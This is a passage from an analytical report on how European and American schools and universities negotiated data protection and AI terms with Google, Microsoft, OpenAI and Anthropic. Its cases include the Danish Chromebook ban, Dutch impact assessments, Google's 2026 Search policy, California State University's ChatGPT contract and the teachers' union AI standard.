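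If Google also uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, and the school has in effect handed over its pupils' data. A public school needs a legal basis to share the data this way, and a vendor's standard terms do not provide one. American law is looser, since a school can have "direct control" under FERPA by accepting terms the vendor wrote.

Each country has a regulator that can order a data controller to stop processing personal data. The Danish regulator directed its orders at the schools, not Google. This was hard on the schools, but it gave them a reason to refuse Google's terms that the company could not dispute.

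### Denmark: a ban in one town

The Danish dispute began in 2019, when a father in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, complained that his young son's school account had exposed the boy's name, school and class on YouTube. The Danish Data Protection Agency found that the municipality had not properly assessed the risks of Google's products and in September 2021 ordered it to do so.

The result did not satisfy the agency, which on 14 July 2022 banned Helsingør from handling pupils' data with Chromebooks and Workspace until it had carried out a full impact assessment and brought its use of them into line with the law. One of the agency's concerns was that pupils' data could leave Europe when Google provided technical support.

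The agency upheld the ban on 18 August, and pupils began the school year without their Chromebooks. Three weeks later it suspended the ban to give Helsingør time to fix the problems. The schools had built lessons around the laptops and had no replacement ready, so a long ban would have hurt the pupils it was meant to protect. The eight-week ban also affected other municipalities, because about half of Denmark's 98 used the same products and could expect the same order.

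Local Government Denmark, the municipalities' association, then coordinated their case and negotiated with Google for them. A town the size of Helsingør could hardly have done this alone.

### The two uses that Denmark rejected

On 30 January 2024 the agency issued one decision for 53 municipalities. It went through the purposes for which they passed pupils' data to Google and accepted most of them:

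| Google's purpose | The agency's view |
|---|---|
| Providing the services | Lawful |
| Making the services more secure and reliable | Lawful |
| Communicating with the municipalities and others | Lawful |
| Meeting legal obligations | Lawful |
| Maintaining and improving Workspace for Education, the Chrome browser and ChromeOS, the system that runs Chromebooks | No legal basis |
| Measuring the performance of Chrome and ChromeOS and developing new features for them | No legal basis |

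Denmark's law on public schools lets municipalities use digital tools for teaching. The agency read this as letting Google use the data it needs to run those tools safely, but not use children's data to develop its products. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since fixing a program that keeps crashing could count as improving reliability, which is allowed, or as maintenance, which is not. Still, the agency gave the municipalities a short, exact list of demands, which Florida did not give the College Board.

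The municipalities had until 1 March to explain how they would comply and until 1 August to do so. The agency named three possible solutions. Municipalities could stop passing on the data, which would probably require new technical controls from Google. Google could stop using the data for the two purposes. Or parliament could pass a clearer law, which would have removed the legal problem without changing what Google did with the data.

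Before the August deadline, Local Government Denmark announced that Google had agreed to new terms under which it would no longer use the pupils' data for the two disputed purposes. The father had complained five years earlier.

Checking that Google keeps to these terms is harder, because outsiders can't easily see what the company or its subcontractors do with data on their own servers. The Danish agency asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, how much a customer has to know about subcontractors. In October 2024 the board answered that the customer, as data controller, should have the identity of every subcontractor readily available, however long the chain. Ontario's school boards would have benefited from such a rule before an intruder used a PowerSchool subcontractor's login.

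### How a shared impact assessment works

The Danish municipalities bargained with Google because a regulator had forced them to. Dutch schools and universities approached the company before any ban, with an assessment of its products already done.

The GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to address them. One assessment may cover similar uses by many organisations, so a purchasing body can commission a thorough study for a whole sector instead of leaving each school to complete its own from the vendor's marketing material.

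The Dutch version has developed into roughly this sequence:

1. The purchasing body hires specialists, often the consultancy Privacy Company, who collect the vendor's contracts and technical documents and list what the vendor admits to collecting.
2. Testers create accounts and carry out scripted tasks, such as writing a document or opening a video, while recording the traffic that leaves the computer. They also use their legal right to ask the vendor for all the data it holds on the test users, and they compare its answer with what they recorded.
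3. Lawyers decide whether each use of the data has a legal basis, and rate each risk by how likely and how serious it is.
4. The vendor sees the draft, corrects mistakes and offers changes to the product or the contract.
5. If high risks remain, the controllers must consult the national regulator before going ahead. It normally has eight weeks to give advice, can take six more in complex cases, and can forbid the use.
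6. The purchasing body publishes the assessment, signs any new contract and later tests whether the vendor has kept its promises.

The second step separates this process from ordinary due diligence, because Dutch purchasing bodies go into negotiations with evidence they collected themselves. QCA, by contrast, accepted ETS's figures, and Los Angeles apparently did not look at what its own chatbot was sending to other companies. The fourth step gives the vendor a chance to fix a problem before the public reads about it, and the fifth gives it a deadline.

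### What Dutch schools won from Google in 2021

The University of Groningen and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences commissioned the assessment of Google's education software, alongside a similar one for the central government. The first version, in 2020, found ten high risks. Google made some changes, but eight high risks remained in March 2021.

Most of them concerned diagnostic data, the records of who uses which function and when. Google considered itself the controller of these records, so it could decide what to do with them. The assessment also criticised the use of a single account for everything. A pupil could click from a school document to YouTube and move from the school's contract to Google's consumer terms without noticing.

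SURF, a cooperative that buys technology for Dutch universities and colleges, and SIVON, which does the same for schools, led the education sector's talks with Google. They consulted the Dutch data protection regulator, which in early summer 2021 advised schools to stop using the software before the new school year unless Google solved the problems. The government told parliament on 8 July that the two sides had reached an agreement.

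Google agreed to act as processor for diagnostic data as well as for the documents and emails that users create. It could use this data for only three purposes, which were broadly providing and improving the services, fixing security problems and faults, and delivering updates. It could not use the data for advertising, and the purchasing bodies gained the right to have auditors check compliance. The first purpose looks wider than what the Danish agency later allowed, but in the Netherlands Google improves the service on the schools' instructions, while the Danish agency had objected to Google doing so for its own purposes.

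The agreement had two large gaps. First, it did not cover the Chrome browser or ChromeOS. Google promised to build a version of these in which it would act as a data processor, but Dutch schools had to wait until 2023 for it. Second, the agreement mainly covered what Google calls core services, such as Gmail, Docs and Classroom. Google offers Search and YouTube as "additional services" under different terms. The American dispute of 2026 is about Search, so copying the Dutch contract would not have settled it.

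### The same method applied to Microsoft's AI assistant

SURF has since used the method on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Privacy Company carried out the assessment, which SURF published in December 2024. It found four high risks, and SURF advised universities and schools not to use Copilot for now. Microsoft had not made clear what data it kept about people's use of Copilot, and it gave incomplete replies to test users who asked for their data. Copilot could also produce false statements about real people that a busy reader might believe.

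Microsoft responded with more documentation and some changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its risk rating. SURF no longer saw any high risks, but it still advised caution and listed two medium risks: the inaccurate personal information and the 18 months for which Microsoft kept some diagnostic data.

SURF could recommend against Copilot because few lessons depended on it yet. Dutch schools did not have that freedom with Google in 2021 and needed the regulator's deadline to strengthen their position. An assessment is probably most useful before a product becomes part of the working day, and AI assistants had not yet done so.

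The Copilot assessment also shows how far data protection law can influence an AI model's behaviour. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so it covers false statements about people, but not a wrong explanation of photosynthesis or a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay. An assessment also describes the product as testers found it, and a model update can make parts of the assessment out of date within weeks.

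### Google switches on Gemini

American schools ran into the update problem in August 2026, when Google added a tab for its Gemini chatbot to Google Classroom, which many teachers use to assign and collect work. Students could use the tab to get help with assignments and to make quizzes and flashcards. Google told administrators that the tab was on by default for teachers and students of all ages, but would stay off for students at schools that had already turned off Gemini in Classroom.

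The change was narrower than some of the alarm suggested. It applied only to schools that had already given pupils the Gemini app or a related study tool, Gemini Notebook, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for children. But Google did not ask these schools first, and several administrators learned of the change afterwards. Common Sense Media had judged Google's school version of Gemini "High Risk" in January, partly because it treated a sixth grader and a high-school senior the same. Google had announced a similar default for the 2025 school year and then dropped it.

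Google treated these schools' consent to a separate Gemini chatbot as consent to put it beside every assignment. Google could reasonably say that the schools had already chosen Gemini, but a school may be happy for pupils to open a chatbot when a teacher suggests it and still not want it beside all their work.

Some educators welcomed or at least accepted Gemini. One, interviewed for Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), pointed out that nearly all his students could already use it on their phones, and said the real divide was over "who is learning to use AI". Another interviewee worried that easy access would cause her teachers to lose their creativity and professional judgment.

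### New York and Los Angeles ban AI for a year

The country's two largest school districts took the opposite course within weeks. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in early September New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles followed with restrictions for pupils of all ages. Both districts said they would use the year to write policies. The Los Angeles rule covers generative AI on school devices, so it does not apply to pupils' own phones.

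Parents had campaigned for a ban in New York since the previous year, so the Gemini tab cannot be the only cause. At this point, each district used its existing power to decide what children do in class instead of asking Google for better terms.

But the districts could not fully carry out a ban on generative AI, because Google had built some of it into Search. AI Overview puts a machine-written summary at the top of many results pages, and AI Mode is a chatbot within Search. Common Sense Media (2026) warned in July that schools could turn off the separate Gemini chatbot but not Search's AI answers. It also judged the answers unsafe for children, because they repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis and gave unreliable information.

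Its researchers had run 2,600 searches and checked 2,100 of the sources that Google cited. Google told Education Week that it could not reproduce many of the results and that its own tests showed better answers. Answers to the same search can vary from day to day, so both may have reported honestly, and a school cannot rely on one round of tests by either side. Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also asked Google in late October to explain its research.

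### Search with AI, or no Search

On 3 November Google reversed its August default. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that Google said Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all be "entirely off" for school pupils until administrators turned them on. Administrators would be able to turn Search on or off, but could not turn off only the AI inside it. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said a school that simply wanted AI off would "have the choice to not have Search on at all".

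Google soon clarified that schools could refuse the Gemini products and keep Search, but that AI Overview and AI Mode would come with it. The new controls are due in early 2027:

| Feature | What schools could do before | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and Gemini Notebook | Turn them off | Off unless the school turns them on |
| Gemini in Classroom | Turn it off, if they noticed that it was on | Off unless the school turns it on |
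| AI Overview | Nothing within Google's settings | Comes with Search |
| AI Mode | Nothing within Google's settings, according to Common Sense Media | Comes with Search |
| Google Search | Use it, with AI answers included | Off unless the school turns it on, with AI answers included |

Google gave three reasons. It had surveyed administrators and teachers, and it wrote in a blog post that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). It said Search and AI were too "deeply integrated" to separate. It also said school Search would improve because the default would become Guided Learning, which takes pupils through a problem in steps without giving them the answer, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

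The first reason is sound for the Gemini products, since a school now has to choose them. It is weak for Search, because Google left out the control that many schools wanted. The third reason would matter more if pupils could not skip the steps, and a district would have to test whether they can.

Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the decision a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the timing, two months after the bans, was no coincidence. She may be right that the bans prompted the announcement, but they could equally explain the part she would like, Gemini no longer being on by default. Google described the changes as a response to educators' feedback.

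### Los Angeles removes the summaries itself

The Los Angeles district at first said only that it was reviewing the announcement, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). It had already disabled AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year. On Friday 13 November, campaigners from the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from pupils' school devices.

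The district did not announce the change. Parents worked it out by filming their children's screens, according to an Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district then confirmed the change and said it was temporary. It probably used another company's software to hide the summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia and some other districts have reportedly written browser plug-ins that do the same.

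This is the clearest case in the American dispute of a public customer changing a running product without the vendor's agreement. It also weakens Google's second reason. Phillips is right that nobody can take all the AI out of Search, because Google also uses AI to rank results. But the parents objected to the summary on the page, and the district removed it over a weekend. Google itself introduced a filter in 2024 that shows only web links.

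The workaround has drawbacks that an off switch provided by Google would not have. The district has to maintain it, a change in the design of the results page could break it without warning, and it works only on school devices. Los Angeles banned generative AI in early September, but its pupils kept seeing AI summaries for about ten weeks afterwards. A smaller district without a technology department might not have managed the workaround.

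### Workers, lawmakers and parents

Opposition also came from inside Google. More than 550 employees signed a union petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI without losing Search, according to *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026). The signatories feared that press coverage made Google look as if it was "punishing schools for not using AI", and that lost trust could lead to job losses on the education team. They make up well under 1 percent of Google's workforce, so they are unlikely to force a change by themselves. Parents and educators also protested outside Google's offices in six cities.

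A Google spokesperson told EdSurge in November that the approach "isn't final", but as of early December the company had not changed it.

On 9 November, Senator Ed Markey wrote to Google's chief executive that the policy put schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). Around 1 December, 39 Democrats in Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing that Google was using its dominance in search to "coerce schools" into choosing its AI teaching tools over competitors' products.

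This is a complaint about *tying*, in which a seller with power over one product makes customers take a second one. It has some basis, because a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. But the lawmakers wrote that Google was forcing Guided Learning into Classroom, and under the November plan schools can refuse the AI in Classroom. Their argument applies better to Search, although Google can answer that AI Overview is a feature of Search and not a second product. Describing it as "deeply integrated" may therefore also serve as a legal defence.

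On 1 December parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and are not asking for money. Google said that it gives schools control over classroom technology and would review the claims. The order would go further than New York or Los Angeles did, because it would also remove Gemini from districts that chose it.

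### Why Google conceded more in Europe

European schools could tell Google that the law did not allow them to accept its terms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way, because the other side then has to concede or lose the deal. The Danish order and the Dutch regulator's advice put schools in this position. Both put pressure on the schools, but Google would have lost customers across much of Denmark or the Netherlands at once if the schools had stopped using its software.

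No American regulator has put Google in that position. New York and Los Angeles imposed their own bans, so Google can wait for them to change their minds, and both bans are due to expire after a year. A state law against showing AI answers to young pupils in school would bind districts more firmly and put them closer to the Danish position.

Joint bargaining mattered almost as much. Local Government Denmark, SURF and SIVON each represented a large part of a national market and could pay for lawyers and technical tests that a single town could not afford. New York and Los Angeles together teach only about 3 percent of American public-school pupils. Many American districts share a standard privacy contract, but it covers data, and no organization negotiates with Google over product design for all of them. Microsoft and Anthropic have accepted a contract standard written by a teachers' union,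 which gives districts a competing offer to cite in negotiations.

Lock-in explains less of the difference than one might expect. Helsingør was as dependent on Chromebooks as any American district, and the Danish agency had to suspend its ban. Schools have more freedom in the Search dispute, because a search engine is far easier to replace than every pupil's laptop. Several districts are considering other search providers, some of which let users turn AI answers off. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's technology chief, drew applause at the committee meeting when he said that the district was not bound to Google's products. If districts switched, Google would lose children who might otherwise have grown up using its search engine, so carrying out its threat to withdraw Search would hurt Google too.

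The kind of change that customers wanted probably mattered most. Google could stop using Danish pupils' data for product development without altering anything that a pupil saw. Even so, its promised version of ChromeOS for Dutch schools took about two years. AI answers are now central to how Google presents Search, and by offering a version without them, Google would concede that some customers are better off without the feature. The technical obstacle looks small, and Google already varies school Search by country. According to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*, new settings for saving pupils' searches will reach the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria only in 2027. Google does not explain the delay, though European data protection law is a plausible reason.

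European schools might do no better than Los Angeles if they objected to AI Overview on the grounds that it does pupils' thinking for them. Their strongest legal tool is data protection law, and a summary of the causes of the First World War contains no personal data about the pupil. They could still challenge what Google records when a pupil searches, but that might not lead Google to offer a way to turn AI Overview off.

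If Google keeps to its plan, Los Angeles will have to decide in early 2027 whether to keep Google's ordinary search results or move half a million pupils to another search engine in the middle of a school year. Keeping them would mean turning on Search with the AI answers included and continuing to hide those answers with its own software.

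## ChatGPT at California State University and the teachers' union AI standard

Los Angeles worked around Google's AI answers after the fact, but a customer can also try to settle such matters in writing before it starts using a product. Two American agreements did this in very different ways. In 2025, California State University administrators signed a contract for ChatGPT that surprised student representatives. The American Federation of Teachers, a union with nearly 1.9 million members, negotiated a standard for AI in schools that Microsoft accepted in September 2026 and Anthropic in November.

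### Half a million accounts without a tender

California State University (CSU) has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees on 22 campuses. Its leaders want it to become the first AI-powered university system in the United States. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that they gave OpenAI a $17 million contract without competitive bidding. The contract paid for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. CSU and OpenAI signed it in January 2025, and *ChatGPT's biggest deployment yet* (Fore and Suarez, 2025) covered the announcement on 4 February.

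KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that Katie Karroum, an officer of the Cal State Student Association, was shocked by news of the deal. She would have expected the chancellor's office to meet with the association, which represents all of the system's students.

In May 2026 the university renewed the contract for three years. It did well on price both times:

| Period | Accounts | Price | Price per account per month |
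|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $8.00 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| Three years from July 2026 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $1.60 |

LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that, according to public records, the university paid a much lower rate under the first contract than other universities did, though for far more users. The last row makes the renewal look slightly better than it is, because 675,000 is well above the roughly 533,000 current students and employees. Dividing the new price among only those people gives about $2 a month each. Students can now keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate, which helps them and also gives OpenAI more time to turn them into paying customers.

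### What the first contract let the university decide

The first contract, published by the news site CalMatters, has mostly strong terms on data. OpenAI (2026) promises not to train any models, its own or others', on what students and staff type or upload, or on the answers they get. The university can have its data exported or destroyed on request. OpenAI must report an unauthorised disclosure within 72 hours and reimburse the university for dealing with it. The contract also cancels all click-through agreements, so OpenAI cannot change the terms by having someone accept new ones on screen.

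One sentence in an appendix weakens the training ban. It lets OpenAI keep using information "to improve OpenAI's systems and services" after removing everything that identifies a person or the university. The main contract forbids OpenAI to use the university's content to improve its services without explicit agreement, but the appendix prevails where the two conflict. The university could argue that improving a system need not mean training a model, so the training ban still stands. Deleting the sentence would have been easier, and somebody apparently did edit the same appendix to protect California's legal immunity.

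The university also has more power over the data than students might expect. Administrators at the Chico campus told The Orion, its student newspaper, that they would not actively monitor conversations. They can still get detailed records of use in some circumstances, such as to meet a legal obligation.

The contract gives the university far less say over how ChatGPT behaves. Its main terms do not cover whether the chatbot should write a student's essay or how it should answer a student in crisis. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, but not that its answers will be accurate. The university owns the answers and is solely responsible for judging whether they are accurate and suitable.

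OpenAI may also update the service when it chooses. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the university, which can then leave on thirty days' notice with a partial refund. An update that made ChatGPT more likely to do a student's coursework would not reduce what it can do, so the university would have no right to a warning. By contrast, the OpenAI usage policies that the university must follow stay fixed at the version in force when the contract began or was last renewed.

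The contract caps OpenAI's liability for most failures at what the university paid in the previous twelve months, which is at most about $17 million. Exceptions include gross negligence and breaches of confidentiality. The contract gives no rights to third parties, so a student harmed by ChatGPT would have to sue on some other ground.

The first contract expired in June 2026. Under the renewal, the university can cancel each year if it gives advance notice, LAist reports. This probably protects the university better than the old clause on updates, because it can now leave without showing that the product does less than before. Cancelling would still mean taking a tool away from half a million people. CSU is OpenAI's largest partner in higher education, according to Local News Matters (2026). It might have won advance notice of model updates, or a period on the old version, if it had bargained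 for them as hard as it did on price.

### The argument over the renewal

In January 2026, faculty delivered a petition asking the university's leaders to cancel the contract. They argued that ChatGPT Edu was "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, said general-purpose chatbots are a bad fit for universities, which have to produce reliable knowledge and cite their sources. She also objected to the cost. The system faced $144 million in budget cuts, and the new contract's annual price is about 9 percent of that amount.

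Her colleague Martha Lincoln had a more serious worry, that by handing out ChatGPT the university implies it is "fine and safe to use". People have sued in California, claiming that ChatGPT led to suicide or psychological harm. The contract strengthens her point because it leaves the university to judge whether the answers are suitable, and no university could check the answers ChatGPT gives to half a million users.

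The administration says that access to good AI tools is a matter of equity and that students need to prepare for work. It also says it consulted widely before renewing. A systemwide advisory committee on generative AI and its three subcommittees unanimously recommended the new contract. Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ* says the committee includes representatives of the faculty senate, so faculty had a voice by 2026. But the committee only gives advice, and a unanimous vote during a public dispute suggests that few of its members shared the petitioners' view.

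Some faculty defended the deal. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State wrote that without it some students would use the free version of ChatGPT, with less protection for their data. That is a good argument, given the contract's terms on training. Taiyo Inoue, who teaches mathematics at the Maritime Academy, said the agreement gives the university an "opportunity to help shape the future of AI in education". The first contract gave the university no right to do so. Any influence would have to be informal, perhaps through the 63 faculty projects on teaching with AI that the system is running.

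Both sides can cite the system's own 2025 survey. Among the students who answered, 95 percent had used an AI tool and 84 percent had used ChatGPT, which supports the administration's view that students will use it anyway. But 82 percent worried that AI would harm their job security. The ChatGPT figure does not separate the university's version from the free one, so it does not show how many students use the version the university bought. *Cal State Struck a Surprise Deal with OpenAI*, a digest by the aggregator Ground News, reports more than 94,000 responses, from roughly one in six of the people eligible. It also reports that only 0.7 percent of students and 16 percent of faculty had completed the voluntary training. If that is right, the university distributed the tool much faster than it trained people to use it.

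Students mostly lacked consistent rules. In February 2026, the Cal State Student Association complained that some professors encourage AI use while others punish any sign of it, "creating confusion, fear, and mistrust". The university did not need anyone else's agreement to fix this. It promised clear and consistent guidance when it announced the renewal, but a spokesperson had no details.

### A union negotiates for its members

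The American Federation of Teachers and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, already had ties to the AI companies. In July 2025 the union had set up the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre for teachers in New York, through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The academy also makes the agreement with each company. The American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’* (2026) describes months of intense negotiations, made necessary by the lack of meaningful federal and state rules.

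The union's president, Randi Weingarten, called anything short of legally enforceable terms "simply a wish list", Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported. Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed on 7 September 2026. The text of National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) runs to 31 pages and sets out ten principles:

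| Principle | What the company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | Keep the data of pupils, teachers and districts out of model training, even after removing names | It may use the data to detect harm and to improve safety tools |
| 2. Data minimisation | Collect only what the product needs, with no keystroke logging, long-term profiling or biometrics | A district can approve exceptions in writing |
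| 3. Customer ownership | Let districts export their data and decide how long to keep it | Deletion can take 180 days |
| 4. Human oversight | Leave room for a person to review decisions, offer no companion chatbots, and let districts switch products off by age or grade | A wrong answer is not a breach if the company keeps reasonable safeguards |
| 5. Accountability | Hold or pursue outside certifications, and report data breaches within 72 hours | There is no fixed deadline for putting a violation right |
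| 6. Security | Encrypt data, restrict access and pay outsiders to test the defences each year | The test results are confidential |
| 7. Transparency for families | Publish plain-language guides within 90 days | Families cannot enforce this |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | Offer all pupils the same features, and pay for an independent study of how well the products serve different groups | Districts cannot enforce the study |
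| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Give notice of major new features and a way to turn them off, and let customers take their data elsewhere | Most new features can be on until somebody turns them off |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | Respect the bans on training and on selling data permanently | The duty to report a breach may end after two years |

Unlike CSU's contract, the standard covers how a product behaves. Companies may not offer features that simulate friendship, encourage pupils to disclose sensitive information or keep them engaged for longer than the learning task requires. They must assess how their products handle self-harm, abuse and violence. Features that act on a pupil's behalf outside the company's systems, for example by sending a message, must stay off until an administrator turns them on.

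The study under the eighth principle is also better protected than most vendor-funded research, because the academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers and the company cannot edit, delay or suppress the findings.

The drafting is careless in places. The ninth principle requires a company to report data breaches for as long as it holds a customer's data, but the tenth allows that duty to end two years after the agreement does. A checklist at the back refers to "required 30-day notices" of new features, but the ninth principle sets no period and leaves notice to each district's existing contract. The 30-day figure may be left over from an earlier draft. A district that wants 30 days' notice should write it into its own agreement.

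### What companies may still do with the data

The training ban has an exception for safety. A company may process pupils' data to detect dangers such as self-harm, grooming and threats of violence, and may use that data to improve a specific safety tool. It may use only the minimum necessary and must prove that each use qualifies. The exception is sensible because a tool that recognises when a child is writing about suicide has to learn from the way children write.

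Checking this will be harder, because the standard allows a safety function to be part of a broader model, and an outsider can hardly tell whether only the safety function improved. The main safeguard is a yearly statement, signed by a senior company officer, that no data crossed over. The company has to provide it only if the academy asks. Companies must also keep records that auditors can review.

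*Telemetry* is technical information about a product's use, similar to the diagnostic data in Google's dispute with Dutch schools. Once a company has removed everything that could identify a person, the standard treats telemetry separately from pupils' data. The company may then use it to fix faults and "to make product improvements", but not to train generative models, build profiles or sell advertising.

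Sparks objects that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. She gives the example of an AI tool connecting a pupil's essay about a family holiday in Maine with a teacher's request for help in writing to a child whose parents are divorcing. Studies have shown that models can do this kind of matching, though not with pupils' data. Essays and letters are not technical information, so the ban on training should cover her example. But a sub-clause under that ban lets companies use de-identified data "for Telemetry Data", and a company that read it broadly could treat anonymised content as telemetry, which has looser rules. A district could prevent this by asking for a list of what the company counts as telemetry.

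### Which products and which schools

The standard applies only to AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for pupils, teachers and administrators. It leaves out general-purpose products for search, communication, office work and several other uses, even if a school has licensed them. This probably excludes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant Dutch universities tested, since Microsoft sells it mainly to workplaces. Pupils may do much of their work in such programs. Several of the security certificates Microsoft listed in the agreement apply to Microsoft 365 as a whole, so a pupil may move between covered and uncovered tools under one account without noticing.

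OpenAI has not signed the standard, but the same definition would matter at CSU if it did. The standard counts any educational institution in the United States as a customer, so a university could probably ask for the same terms. OpenAI might then argue that ChatGPT Edu was not designed for education, which is also a complaint in the faculty petition.

A district also has to ask for the protections. The National Academy for AI Instruction's version for Anthropic uses the same words as Microsoft's, binding the company towards a customer "who has opted in", though Anthropic may choose to extend the protections to everyone. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, explains that districts can add them from 1 November 2026 without renegotiating or renewing their contracts. Accounts of Anthropic's agreement are less clear about the need to opt in. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic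 enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that the terms will apply to the company's existing agreements with districts, and the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement* (2026) announced that they would be enforceable in thousands of schools.

The standard covers products used under an agreement between the company and an educational institution, but Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July 2026, gives individual accounts to verified teachers who sign up on their own. Their protection comes mainly from Anthropic's own terms, which rule out training on their chats and files. Sparks reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload pupils' work without further approval from the district may still break federal privacy law. The National Education Policy Center carried a critic's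 complaint that Anthropic was "playing with fire" by encouraging teachers to upload class lists and attendance records.

Anthropic's terms are stricter than the standard on data deletion. Anthropic deletes its copies of a district's data within 30 days after the district leaves, the same deadline OpenAI promised CSU, while the standard allows 180 days. The standard only sets a minimum, so a district that already has a good contract may gain little data protection from it.

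### When a company breaks the rules

If the academy discovers that a company has broken one of the principles, the two sides first discuss how to fix the problem, and the company gets a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances" to do so. The academy cannot expel the company because the fix is unfinished if the company is working on it diligently. If they disagree about whether there was a breach, senior people on both sides must confer before any expulsion. The academy must also usually give the company five business days to comment before naming it in public.

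CSU's contract was tougher here, since either side could end it if the other failed to fix a material breach within thirty days. Under the standard, a company could probably prolong a dispute for months. But in an emergency, the academy, the union or a district can go straight to court, for instance to stop illegal training.

The agreement lasts two years, and both sides must renew it in writing. A company can also withdraw on 60 days' notice. The bans on training and sale remain in force afterward, and so should any terms a district has already written into its own contract, at least until that contract ends. A district that waits to opt in therefore risks losing the chance to ask for those terms, as would happen if Microsoft withdrew next spring.

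Three kinds of people might want to sue:

| Who | What they can enforce |
|---|---|
| The academy | The company's commitments under the standard |
| A district that has opted in | The terms in its own contract, with whatever remedies that contract allows |
| Pupils, parents and individual teachers | No right of their own under the standard, though other laws may give them one |

The second row is weaker than it looks because the standard leaves in place any limits on damages that a district has already accepted. If a contract capped the vendor's liability at the previous year's payments, as CSU's did for most failures, the cap on a free product would be zero. The district could still end the contract or ask a court to order the company to stop.

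Even these rights go further than the Student Privacy Pledge did. Companies also agree to defend the academy and the union against claims by districts or users over the products. This protects the union but gives the company control of the defence.

### A "giant nothingburger"?

Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigned for New York's moratorium on AI, called the standard "a giant nothingburger". She told Keierleber that it did not adequately address parents' concerns about AI's effects on children's well-being and learning.

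She is largely right about learning. The ten principles would not stop a chatbot from writing a pupil's essay, as long as it labelled itself as AI and kept the data private. She goes too far on well-being, because the ban on companion features and the rules on self-harm address real dangers. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, replied that the standard is a chance to "raise the bar". He conceded that AI can hold pupils back when schools use it casually and without teachers' oversight. On 2 December, four days before the deadline, Microsoft published the guide for families that the seventh principle requires.

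The union also still wants to keep AI away from some children. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* that in May the union called for a ban on AI tools from kindergarten through the early elementary grades. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York branch, said the standard begins to address his privacy concerns, but he still supports the city's one-year ban and wants trained teachers to examine the tools before anyone considers lifting it.

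These positions are compatible, because a union can try to limit AI and still want protection where schools use it. But the agreement describes the standard as "a seal of excellence", and companies can advertise it to the same districts that the union is urging to limit AI. A parent who sees the seal may reasonably assume that teachers recommend the product.

### Who pays the academy

The companies' money is a more awkward problem. The academy can expel a company from the standard, but three of its partners are companies it has to police or wants to sign up. Microsoft's agreement comes up for renewal in September 2028 and the partnership runs until about 2030, so the academy will have to decide whether Microsoft should stay in the standard while Microsoft is still helping to fund the academy. Reading First's advisers were in a similar position when publishers paid them and states relied on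 their advice.

The American Federation of Teachers can answer that it published its nine principles for technology in schools in 2024, before the money arrived and a year before the academy existed. The union also disclosed the partnership from the start, whereas states often did not know about the Reading First advisers' ties. A district that has opted in can enforce its own contract without the academy's help, so a timid academy would do the most harm to districts that have not opted in.

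These replies make deliberate favouritism less likely, but the academy still has an incentive to be patient with a funder, and the open-ended period for fixing a breach makes that easy. The academy could reduce the problem by handing decisions about breaches to a panel that the companies do not fund.

### Few adopters so far

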